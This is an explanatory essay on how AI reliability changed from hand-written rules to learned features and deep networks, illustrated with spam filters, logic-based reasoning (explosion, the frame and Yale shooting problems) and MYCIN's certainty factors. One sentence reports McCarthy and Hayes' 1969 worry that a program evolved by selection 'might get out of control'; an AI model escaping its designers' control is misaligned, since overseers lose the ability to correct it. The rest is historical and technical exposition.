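# From hand-coded knowledge to deep learning: how each change of method altered the reliability of AI

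## Rules, features, representations and the meaning of reliability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to automate tasks that people do by thinking, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a letter or recognising a face. Its main method has changed twice since the 1950s. Until the late 1980s most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people wrote facts and rules in a readable formal language and a general reasoning procedure applied them. Machine learning, which took over in the 1990s, sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to examples. In its earlier form, people still chose the features, the measured or computed properties of an input that the program uses to make its decision. Deep networks, which became the leading method in the 2010s, also learn the features from data.

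Each change of method made new tasks possible and altered how programs fail, how easily people can find out why, and how much they can do about it. Junk-mail filtering is a convenient example because engineers have built filters by all three methods and left a fairly candid record of what went wrong.

### Rules written by a person

A rule has the form "if this holds, do that". For example, a spam filter might move a message to the junk folder if the subject line contains "free money", and leave it alone if the sender is in the address book. The earliest spam filters consisted of such rules, together with lists of blocked and approved senders. With rules, a person supplies all the knowledge, and the machine only checks each message against it.

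SpamAssassin, a free filter from the Apache Software Foundation, refines the scheme with points. Every rule that matches a message adds its score to a total, and a high enough total marks the message as junk. (The program also has a learned component, which does not matter here.) A bug ticket, Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010), contains the text of one rule. The rule was meant to catch dates "grossly in the future", often a sign of a forged header, and it searched the date line for this pattern:

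`20[1-9][0-9]`

Each pair of brackets stands for one digit from the range inside it, so the pattern matches every year from 2010 to 2099. The rule's default year is 2006, so its author probably wrote it around then, when a date in that range was suspicious.

### Weights learned over chosen features

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) made two main criticisms of hand-made rules. Junk mail changes, so somebody must keep revising the rules, which is tedious and error-prone. The rules also usually give a yes or no with no degree of confidence, although losing a real message harms the reader far more than seeing one more advertisement. Sahami and colleagues built a filter that learned from mail people had already sorted.

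People still labelled the example messages and decided what the program should measure: which words a message contained, about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties. The other properties included the sender's type of domain (junk almost never came from .edu addresses), the time of arrival, and the share of characters in the subject line that were neither letters nor digits. Most of the 20 were suggested in one short brainstorming meeting. The program then kept the 500 features that were most informative about whether a message was junk, and calculated how much each should count.

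The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the features of a message. The method assumes, "naively", that features occur independently of one another within junk mail, and likewise within legitimate mail. The odds that the message is junk are then

P(junk | x) / P(legitimate | x) = [P(junk) / P(legitimate)] × [P(x₁ | junk) / P(x₁ | legitimate)] × … × [P(xₙ | junk) / P(xₙ | legitimate)]

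Each ratio on the right comes from counting messages in the sorted mail. If a phrase occurs in 10% of junk messages and 0.1% of legitimate ones, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is junk by 100. The logarithm of that ratio is the feature's weight, which sets how strongly the feature affects the decision. Sahami and colleagues had the filter classify a message as junk only if the probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. Starting from even odds, a message would need two phrases of this strength to pass that threshold.

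A program sets its weights using sorted messages called training data. Its builders also need test data, messages not used to set the weights, because a program could score perfectly on the training data by memorising it. Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. With the phrases and other properties added, it caught 98.3% of the junk and flagged no legitimate mail.

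Testing can also show that a plausible idea is a bad one. Dividing junk into pornography and everything else, which was meant to let the program fit each kind more closely, cut the share of junk caught from 94.2% to 77.0% in a separate test. The researchers thought this was mainly because the program had more numbers to estimate and fewer examples from which to estimate them.

### Features learned from the raw text

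Apart from single words, the Bayesian filter could use only evidence that somebody had thought of. A deep network does not have this limit, because it learns to compute a series of representations, each from the one before. A representation is the set of features in which a system encodes an input. The same data can be represented in several ways, and the choice affects which tasks are easy. *What is deep learning*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, gives the example of a colour photograph. It is easy to pick out the red pixels if the file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and easy to make the picture less vivid if it stores hue, saturation and brightness.

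For mail, the program first cuts the text into words or fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers. A layer then takes a list of numbers x and produces a new list h:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of further adjustable numbers. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the previous entries plus a number from b, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. Without the maximum, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The numbers in h are the learned features. The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and the last one produces a probability that the message is junk. Modern text networks have more elaborate layers but work on the same principle.

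All the weights begin as random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. Training improves them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the correct label; a common choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. For every weight w, the training program computes the slope of the loss L, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

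w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The engineer picks the step size η, a small number. In the smallest case, the network has one feature with the value 1 and one weight at 0, and the message is in fact junk. With the usual S-shaped output function, the network gives a probability of 0.5, and the slope of the loss is −0.5. A step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.05 and the probability to about 0.512, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. Training repeats this for millions of weights over many thousands of messages. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

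So people supply the sorted messages, the arrangement of the layers and the loss function, and training produces both the features and their weights. Nobody specifies what a middle layer should compute. The loss depends only on the final output, and it is still an open question why this produces useful features in the middle layers.

### Five questions about reliability

In ordinary speech a reliable system is one that is usually right. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants ask for more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on their practice to divide the reliability of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools) into four properties: consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that a failure does. A high average score guarantees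 none of them. Tracing a failure and repairing it have no place of their own in that scheme, however, and these are the points on which written rules and learned weights differ most. A comparison of the three methods needs a somewhat different set of questions:

1. How often is the system right on cases like those it was built for?
2. What does it do on unfamiliar cases?
3. Does its stated confidence drop when it is likely to be wrong?
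4. Can people trace a failure to a cause?
5. Can they repair that cause without breaking something else?

Learned filters do well on familiar mail. The Bayesian filter of 1998 easily beat an existing set of rules. Deep networks are also accurate. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies from 93.8% for DeBERTa, a fairly small language network, to 96.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in detecting phishing (mail that impersonates a trusted sender in order to steal). Many older learned filters already score above 95% on standard collections, but they were tested on different mail, so these figures cannot show which kind of filter is more accurate.

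Spam filters perform differently on unfamiliar mail. In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino and colleagues (2022) trained filters on one public collection of mail and tested them on others from different sources and years. The table gives the accuracy of two filters trained on TREC07, a collection from 2007. One used naive Bayes and the other used a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes.

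| Test collection | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| TREC07 (2007), held-out messages | 96.65% | 99.38% |
| CSDMC (2010) | 85.66% | 76.45% |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | 83.50% | 56.90% |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 84.09% | 63.87% |
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 94.05% | 37.37% |

Anyone choosing by the first row would have picked the support vector machine. On Ling-Spam, it flagged about 74% of the legitimate messages as spam. Only 17% of that collection is spam, so a filter that let everything through would have been 83% accurate.

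Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Even a small shift can cause errors. When Sahami and colleagues tried their filter on a week of one user's real mail, it caught 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Rule-based filtering is affected too. According to figures in *AURA* (2026), both SpamAssassin and Gmail's filter lost 8 to 9 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines junk caught with false alarms avoided, when a language model had reworded the junk. Filters for text messages show a similar gap between laboratory and use. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that published classifiers, including deep ones, detect over 99% of junk in controlled tests, but every phone app, online service and public model it tested missed more than 5%.

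A filter's mistakes would do less harm if it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. A plain yes-or-no rule reports no confidence. The Bayesian filter outputs a probability, but Sahami and colleagues doubted that this probability was accurate because of the independence assumption. If two phrases nearly always occur together, the formula counts the same evidence twice. Their concern was calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is right. Among messages that a well-calibrated filter rates 90% likely to be junk, about nine in ten are junk.

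The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that deep networks can also produce wrong but highly confident outputs when given unfamiliar inputs. Language models add a complication because users can ask them to state their confidence in words. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) used fixed rules to convert such statements into probabilities, with 0.5 as the default when a reply contained no readable figure, so its calibration scores depend partly on the conversion.

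Written rules make failures easier to trace. On 1 January 2010, SpamAssassin's date rule began to match almost all new mail. O'Shea (2010), in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, told users that the rule added as many as 3.6 points to a message's spam score. Cardwell (2010), in *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug*, described how he found the cause. He noticed a legitimate message with a high score, saw that the date rule had contributed to it, opened the rule file and read the pattern. With a Bayesian filter, one can list the largest weights behind a decision, but the cause may be the sum of many small contributions. A deep network's weights can also be inspected, but millions of them contribute to each output and the numbers in the middle layers have no labels.

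The maintainers fixed the rule by changing one character, a 1 to a 2, and released the correction the same day. The Apache SpamAssassin ticket shows that a developer had made the same change five months earlier, but nobody had sent it to installed copies. One commenter objected that the new pattern would fail in 2020, and the maintainers opened a separate ticket on removing the rule. Rules also interact. Almost two years before the failure, Uhlar (2008) had complained in *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX* that two date rules penalised the same fault, for a combined score of up to 7.3 points.

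Nobody can correct a deep network by editing one weight in this way, because changing one weight alters the effect of the others. Engineers usually add examples and retrain the network instead. When Salman and colleagues retrained their filters on disguised junk messages, the filters became much better at catching similar disguises, but a substantial gap remained for messages disguised in other ways. Combining several filters helped further, though the combinations that caught the most junk also flagged more legitimate messages.

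The three methods were dominant in turn, but their use overlaps. Neural networks date from the 1950s, long before they became the main method, and rule-based software is still widely used. Phone operators apply written rules to the routing and volume of text messages, while apps on the phone run learned classifiers on the content. *SoK* (2025), a study of phishing mail written by language models, tested SpamAssassin as one of five industrial detectors. The methods also borrow from each other. Many of the phrases that Sahami and colleagues gave their learned filter came from a hand-written rule set, which the filter then outperformed.

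## Reasoning by logic, 1956–1991: exceptions and contradictions

A junk-mail rule connects one condition to one action, but early symbolic AI programs were meant to combine many statements and derive conclusions that nobody had written down. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the first well-known program of this kind, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program mostly worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A.

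Steps like this are sound, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. A program that takes only sound steps may fail to find a proof, but if it has no bugs, the reliability of its conclusions depends only on its premises. When a conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, and the proof lists the premises it used.

John McCarthy wanted to extend this from mathematics to everyday life. In 1958 he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes the plan for such a system and for a new programming language to write it in, which became Lisp. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes worked out the plan in more detail. Their "reasoning program" would store its knowledge as sentences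 of logic, search for a course of action that it could prove would achieve its goal, and then carry it out. They also described a simpler version, the Missouri program (its motto was "Show me"), which would only check proofs that a person gave it, much as proof checkers do today.

McCarthy and Hayes also considered evolving programs by simulated natural selection. They thought this might work but called it dangerous, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". With logic, the designer could at least read the statements the program reasoned from.

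### One contradiction is enough

Soundness promises nothing if the premises cannot all be true. Suppose that someone enters these four statements:

1. All birds fly.
2. All penguins are birds.
3. No penguin flies.
4. Tweety is a penguin.

Statements 2 and 4 make Tweety a bird, so by statement 1 Tweety flies. Call this P. Statements 3 and 4 give the opposite, not-P. Now let Q be any sentence at all, such as "this bridge will carry 40 tonnes". The proof of Q is short:

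- P.
- Therefore P or Q, because an "or" sentence is true if either part is.
- Not-P.
- Therefore Q, because at least one of P and Q holds and P does not.

The same steps prove that the bridge will not carry 40 tonnes. Logicians call this explosion: in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction.

The danger is real for programs that use resolution, a proof method from 1965 that became standard in the field, even though a working program might never find this particular proof. To answer a question, such a program adds the denial of the proposed answer to its premises and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, it accepts the answer. When the premises already contradict each other, the search can succeed without using the denial, and the program may then confirm any answer proposed to it.

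Statements 1 to 3 are consistent by themselves, but they imply that there are no penguins. A knowledge base (the stored facts and rules of a symbolic system) could therefore contain all three for years and pass every test, until a user entered a particular animal as a penguin and created a contradiction.

The obvious precaution is to check the whole knowledge base for consistency, but this is hard even in principle. In propositional logic, which treats each simple statement as a unit that is either true or false, the premises are consistent if at least one assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 100 simple statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰, and a computer testing a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods skip most of the assignments and often succeed on very large problems. But the task is NP-complete, which roughly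 means that a method that was fast in every case could be adapted to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, and no one has found a fast method for those in decades of trying.

Consistency is harder to check in first-order logic, which can express "all birds fly". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a sentence follows from others, so none can always decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. A program that lists consequences one after another will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever, and an engineer has no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually find one.

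### Stating what does not change

McCarthy and Hayes ran into a different problem when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another. They used the situation calculus, a notation in which each action leads from one situation to the next. They assumed that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, that the number is in the book, and that the other person is at home. The caller then looks up the number and dials it. They could not prove that a conversation would follow, because nothing implied that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

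They repaired the proof by adding a premise that these facts stay the same, which they admitted was ad hoc. The general difficulty, called the frame problem, is how to describe the effects of actions without also listing everything they leave unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes reckoned that n actions and m changeable properties might require mn statements about what stays the same, or up to 200 for 10 actions and 20 properties. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in a set of lecture slides titled *Actions*, put the number at about twice that, since the statements must cover both true facts staying true and false ones staying false. The knowledge base also becomes awkward to maintain, because anyone who adds a property must consider it against every action.

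Even a complete list would leave the problem of exceptions. McCarthy and Hayes had assumed that looking up a person's phone number and dialling it would lead to a conversation, then thought of seven ways this could fail. For example, someone might have torn the page out of the phone book or inked over the number, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be down. Each exception can be handled by adding a condition to the premises, but there is always another exception. They considered attaching probabilities to sentences instead, but objected that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign them.

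They very tentatively suggested a rule for what *normally* happens. If something normally holds and is consistent with everything else the program has accepted, the program may conclude that it probably holds. They immediately pointed out that no program can carry out this rule in full because of the consistency test.

### Default logic and circumscription

The suggestion requires reasoning that classical logic does not allow, because in classical logic a new premise can only add conclusions. A person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Drawing a conclusion that normally holds and withdrawing it when an exception turns up is called default, or nonmonotonic, reasoning. Two well-known formal versions appeared in a single journal issue in 1980.

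One was by Raymond Reiter, who had already circulated it as a report. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default looks like this:

bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)

The M stands for "it is consistent to assume". If x is a bird, and assuming that x flies contradicts nothing in the program's knowledge base, the program concludes that x flies. If the knowledge base also states that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, assuming that Tweety flies is inconsistent, so the default does not apply and there is no contradiction to cause an explosion.

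This is somewhat circular, because the program's beliefs depend on which defaults it has applied. Reiter solved this by defining acceptable sets of beliefs, which he called extensions. A set E is an extension if the axioms, together with the defaults whose assumptions are consistent with E, yield everything in E and nothing else.

A set of premises can have more than one extension, or consistent set of conclusions. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both. One extension includes the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, and the other includes the conclusion that he is not. A cautious program accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, which seems right. Reiter preferred to think of a reasoner as choosing one extension and keeping it until new information forces a change.

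McCarthy's version was circumscription. One writes an axiom that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and then considers only the minimal models. These are the possible states of affairs that satisfy the axioms and in which nothing can be removed from the set of abnormal things without breaking an axiom. A statement is a conclusion if it is true in all of these models.

McCarthy hoped the same idea would solve the frame problem. A single axiom would replace the hundreds of statements about what stays the same: every fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription would then minimize the abnormalities.

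### The Yale shooting problem

For several years hardly anyone checked whether this worked on a concrete case. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that logicians studied the technical properties of these systems while people with practical problems simply trusted that the logic would support them. They tried a very small story. A person is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone fires the gun at the person. Both authors worked at Yale, and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem. It needs four axioms:

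1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone fires a loaded gun, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact that holds before an event holds after it, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

The events are load, wait and shoot. If we take them in order, nothing forces "alive" to be abnormal with respect to loading, so the person is still alive once the gun is loaded. Nothing forces either fact to be abnormal with respect to waiting, so after the wait the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, the shot then kills the person. This is the intended story, and it contains one abnormality.

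Working backwards from the end gives another story with exactly one abnormality. If the shot is normal with respect to "alive", the person survives it, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 "loaded" must have been abnormal with respect to waiting.

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
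| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | "alive" with respect to shooting | "loaded" with respect to waiting |

Every model contains some abnormality, because the person either dies or survives. Neither of these two models' sets of abnormal things contains the other, so both models are minimal and circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first. Only what is true in both models follows, so the only conclusion about the person's fate is that he ends up alive or dead.

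A cautious program would therefore give an answer too weak to be useful, though not false. A program that followed Reiter's advice and settled on one extension could choose the one in which the victim survives and reason from it as if it were true, which would be much worse for anyone relying on it. The mistake was easy to spot in this story because it had only three events and everyone already knew the right answer. In a knowledge base of realistic size, probably nobody would notice the extra model.

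Hanks and McDermott showed that default logic gave the same two solutions when they replaced the minimising of abnormality with a default. They explained that people prefer the model in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, but that neither system could express a preference about time. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had by then each proposed a system that could. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with this kind of remedy, because someone must first work out the right preference for each problem, and the logic then only records it. Even "as late as possible" is not always right, since it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded if several years passed between loading and firing.

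The paper won a prize at the main American AI conference, and a revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The paper's claim against default logic was probably too broad. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem. Under that default, which makes no use of abnormality, a fact that holds before an action also holds afterwards if it is consistent to assume so.

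Lifschitz shows how to use this default in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which "not X" succeeds if the program fails to prove X. In his example, Alice is in a room, Bob enters, and the program correctly lists both as being in the room. The effect of entering is written as a one-way rule, so the program can infer "Bob is in the room" from "Bob enters", but it can't infer "Bob did not enter" from "Bob is not in the room". The shooting story has only one solution when its effects are written this way, because the unintended solution depends on a backward inference from "the person is alive" to "the gun is unloaded".

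### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that did without defaults. Its title called it "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". For each changeable property, one collects all the actions that can make it true and all those that can make it false, and assumes that the two lists are complete. The property then holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held already and the action did not make it false. In symbols, where do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s:

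F(do(a, s)) ≡ made-true(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬made-false(a, s)]

This is a successor-state axiom. The shooting story needs two:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

After the loading, the gun is loaded. By the first axiom, it is still loaded after the wait because it was loaded before. By the second axiom, the person does not survive the shot. The axioms rule out the unintended solution because no action on the list can unload a gun. In the example with ten actions and 20 properties, 20 of these axioms replace the 200 statements about what stays the same and also describe the effects of the actions. Brachman and Levesque note that each axiom stays short as long as few actions affect any one property.

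Because this is ordinary classical logic, the inference is sound again, but its conclusions may be false if the lists are incomplete. If somebody empties the gun during the wait, the program will still prove that the person dies. Failure on a case that the builders did not foresee is called brittleness. The repair here is easy to find. The builder adds an action called unload and changes the first axiom so that a loaded gun stays loaded only if the action is not unload. Reiter's method also requires every action to have a definite outcome, so it needs further work to cover a coin toss.

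Working out what does not change also takes computing time. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) argued that successor-state axioms remove the effort of writing down what does not change, but not the effort of working it out. To find out whether someone is alive at the end of a long plan, a program has to carry that fact through every step. Carrying 20 facts through 50 actions takes 1,000 applications of the axioms. Thielscher proposed axioms that update a description of the whole state at once, even if parts of that state are unknown.

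### Recording the reasons for beliefs

Successor-state axioms deal with changes in the world. A program may also have to correct a mistaken belief, and then it has to find the other beliefs that depended on it. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoning program and stores the reasons for each belief.

A reason has two lists, one of beliefs that must be present and one of beliefs that must be absent. "Tweety flies" might depend on the presence of "Tweety is a bird" and the absence of "Tweety is an exception". "The cage needs a roof" might depend on "Tweety flies". When a user enters that Tweety is a penguin, the program marks "Tweety is an exception" as present. It then removes "Tweety flies", which has lost its support, and the belief about the roof, which depended on it. Everything else stays as it was. The program keeps the old reasons,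 so if the penguin entry turns out to be a clerical error, it can restore both beliefs without a new proof.

The stored reasons also help with contradictions. If the program concludes both that the cage needs a roof and that it does not, the system can trace the reasons back to the assumptions behind them and withdraw one. This makes failures far easier to find and repair than in a bare list of sentences, and it lets a program show its user the reasons for a conclusion.

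However, Doyle's system cannot determine which assumption is false. If a contradiction depends on three assumptions, dropping any one of them removes it, and choosing well requires knowledge that is not in the record. The system also handles only contradictions that the reasoning program has already found. Circular reasons bring back the difficulty in the Nixon example, which had two extensions. If A is believed when B is absent, and B is believed when A is absent, there are two acceptable states.

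### Search, and what was left to engineers

All these methods depend on finding proofs, which takes a lot of searching. If ten steps are possible at each point, a proof of ten steps is one among ten billion sequences. The Logic Theorist kept its search manageable with heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps to try. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that methods which succeeded on toy problems would not scale up, because the number of combinations grows too fast. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. Proof methods did improve. *Planning & the frame problem*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Rochester, describes the early algorithms as too inefficient for planning and some later ones as more practical.

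In classical logic, running out of time is fairly harmless because the program stops without an answer and the user knows it. With defaults, it can be dangerous because the program may give a wrong answer. The program draws its conclusion when it finds nothing against it, so if it stops looking too early, it may miss the proof that Tweety does not fly and conclude that he does.

Some of the inventors lost faith in the larger programme. Drew McDermott had worked on nonmonotonic logic with Doyle before helping to find the shooting problem. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) attacked the project of writing common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, which Hayes had urged the field to pursue in 1978. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott's attack on the view that most reasoning is deduction.

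As a problem in logic, the frame problem seems to me a poor reason for that loss of faith, at least in hindsight.

Reiter's axioms solve it for worlds in which people can name every action and every action has a definite effect. Default reasoning now has exact definitions and software too. Lifschitz describes programs called answer set solvers, which can find all the acceptable sets of beliefs for defaults of a simple form, including cases with two solutions on which Prolog never finishes.

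Contradiction is different, because explosion is a theorem of classical logic and programming cannot remove it. Logicians have designed weaker systems, called paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. But these must do without some step of the proof about the bridge, usually the last one, which people use all the time. Builders of large systems have more often tried to contain the damage. The makers of the knowledge base Cyc, for example, divided its statements into separate contexts.

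Most of the remaining engineering problems concerned the premises. Someone had to write them, notice when two conflicted, decide which one to give up, and keep the list of effects complete as the world changed. A sound reasoning procedure does not help with writing premises and gives only limited help with the other tasks.

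## MYCIN, 1972–1984: how an expert system was built and tested

While logicians worked on reasoning with exceptions, a group at Stanford University kept the reasoning simple and concentrated on the premises. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. A chemist gave it a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. The formula alone leaves too many possible structures, since 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can join in 366,319 ways. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break to exclude most of them. It then predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and compared it with the measured one.

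Feigenbaum concluded that a program's ability in a field depends mainly on how much specific knowledge it contains about that field, and much less on the power of its general reasoning. This became the argument for expert systems, which are symbolic programs that give advice in one narrow field using rules obtained from human experts.

MYCIN is the best-known early expert system. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, began it at Stanford in 1972 with Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL group and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. It recommended antibiotics, at first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism.

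DENDRAL's rules gave definite answers, but MYCIN needed a way to add up uncertain evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of a 1984 book on the project, attributes this need to the way Cohen and Axline kept using words like "suggests" when they stated their rules.

### From a treatment back to a question

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several rules in English translation. Rule 037 has four conditions: the organism's identity is not yet certain, it is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain violet dye), it is rod-shaped, and it grows in oxygen. The conclusion reads:

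> There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the class of the organism is enterobacteriaceae

The enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

MYCIN did not begin with the patient's symptoms and see which rules applied. It began with the decision it had to make and looked for rules that could settle it, then for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and so on. This is backward chaining. A consultation started like this:

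1. Rule 092, the goal rule, chooses the best drugs if some organism requires treatment. The program therefore had to find out whether one did.
2. By Rule 090, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program asked which organisms the laboratory had found and tried the rule on each.
3. Five rules could help to decide whether an organism was significant. By Rule 038, it probably is if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
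4. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

MYCIN asked the doctor for laboratory results and used its rules only if the doctor did not know them, but it tried the rules first for matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked. When one condition of a rule failed, the program skipped the remaining conditions and did not ask the doctor any questions needed only for those.

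For each property of a patient or organism, MYCIN kept a list of the rules that could determine it. The program added each new rule to the right list automatically, so nobody had to connect the rules to one another. This made the knowledge base easy to extend, and it grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978.

### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that an expert assigned to the rule. Doctors could also attach certainty factors to their answers. Suppose an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and aerobic with certainty 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest of these, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. A condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less counted as false. The builders chose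 this threshold by experiment, partly to stop the program from asking a string of questions about a very weak possibility.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b − ab

Two rules with certainties of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore gave a combined certainty of 0.8 + 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9. The first rule left 0.2 of doubt, and the second removed half of it. The order of the rules made no difference, and the total could not exceed 1.

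Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence on each side and subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the threshold. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, this occasionally led to wrong inferences. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives about 0.995 in the same case.

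The certainty factors also mixed probability with the harm a mistake could do. For example, a rule for burn patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because this organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That was sensible for choosing a treatment, but it meant nobody could check MYCIN's calibration by counting how often conclusions rated 0.8 were true.

### Counting the same evidence twice

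In MYCIN, a second rule supporting a conclusion raised its certainty, whereas in logic a second proof adds nothing. Raising the certainty is right only if the second rule relies on new evidence. Suppose one rule supports an organism at 0.6 because the patient has a low white-cell count, and another expert later adds a rule with the same weight for "leukopenia", the medical name for a low white-cell count. The combined certainty is 0.84, and five such rules would bring it to 0.99, although the doctor has learned nothing more about the patient.

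The way MYCIN stored rules could have a similar effect. Its builders normally split a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules, one for each condition. If each rule has a weight of 0.5 and all three conditions are certain, the separate rules give D a certainty of 0.875, whereas a single rule would give it 0.5. The builders knew this and did not expect it to matter much in practice.

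Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, worked out in 1976 what the combination rule assumes. Let h be a disease and e a finding that supports it. The weight a of the finding is the share of the doubt about h that it removes, so the share that remains is

1 − a = P(not h | e) / P(not h)

A second finding of weight b reduces the remaining share to (1 − a)(1 − b), and subtracting this from 1 gives a + b − ab. But multiplying the shares is correct only if the two findings occur independently, both among all patients and among patients without the disease. Two symptoms of one disease usually don't meet this condition, because the disease makes both more common in the same people.

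The assumption also restricts the weights. Suppose that a disease affects one patient in 11 and that the findings are also independent among patients with the disease. If one finding has a weight of 0.7, the weight of the second cannot exceed about 0.04. MYCIN's experts chose their weights without considering such limits.

Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank diseases in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75. The less likely disease ranks higher because a certainty factor measures how far the evidence changed the probability.

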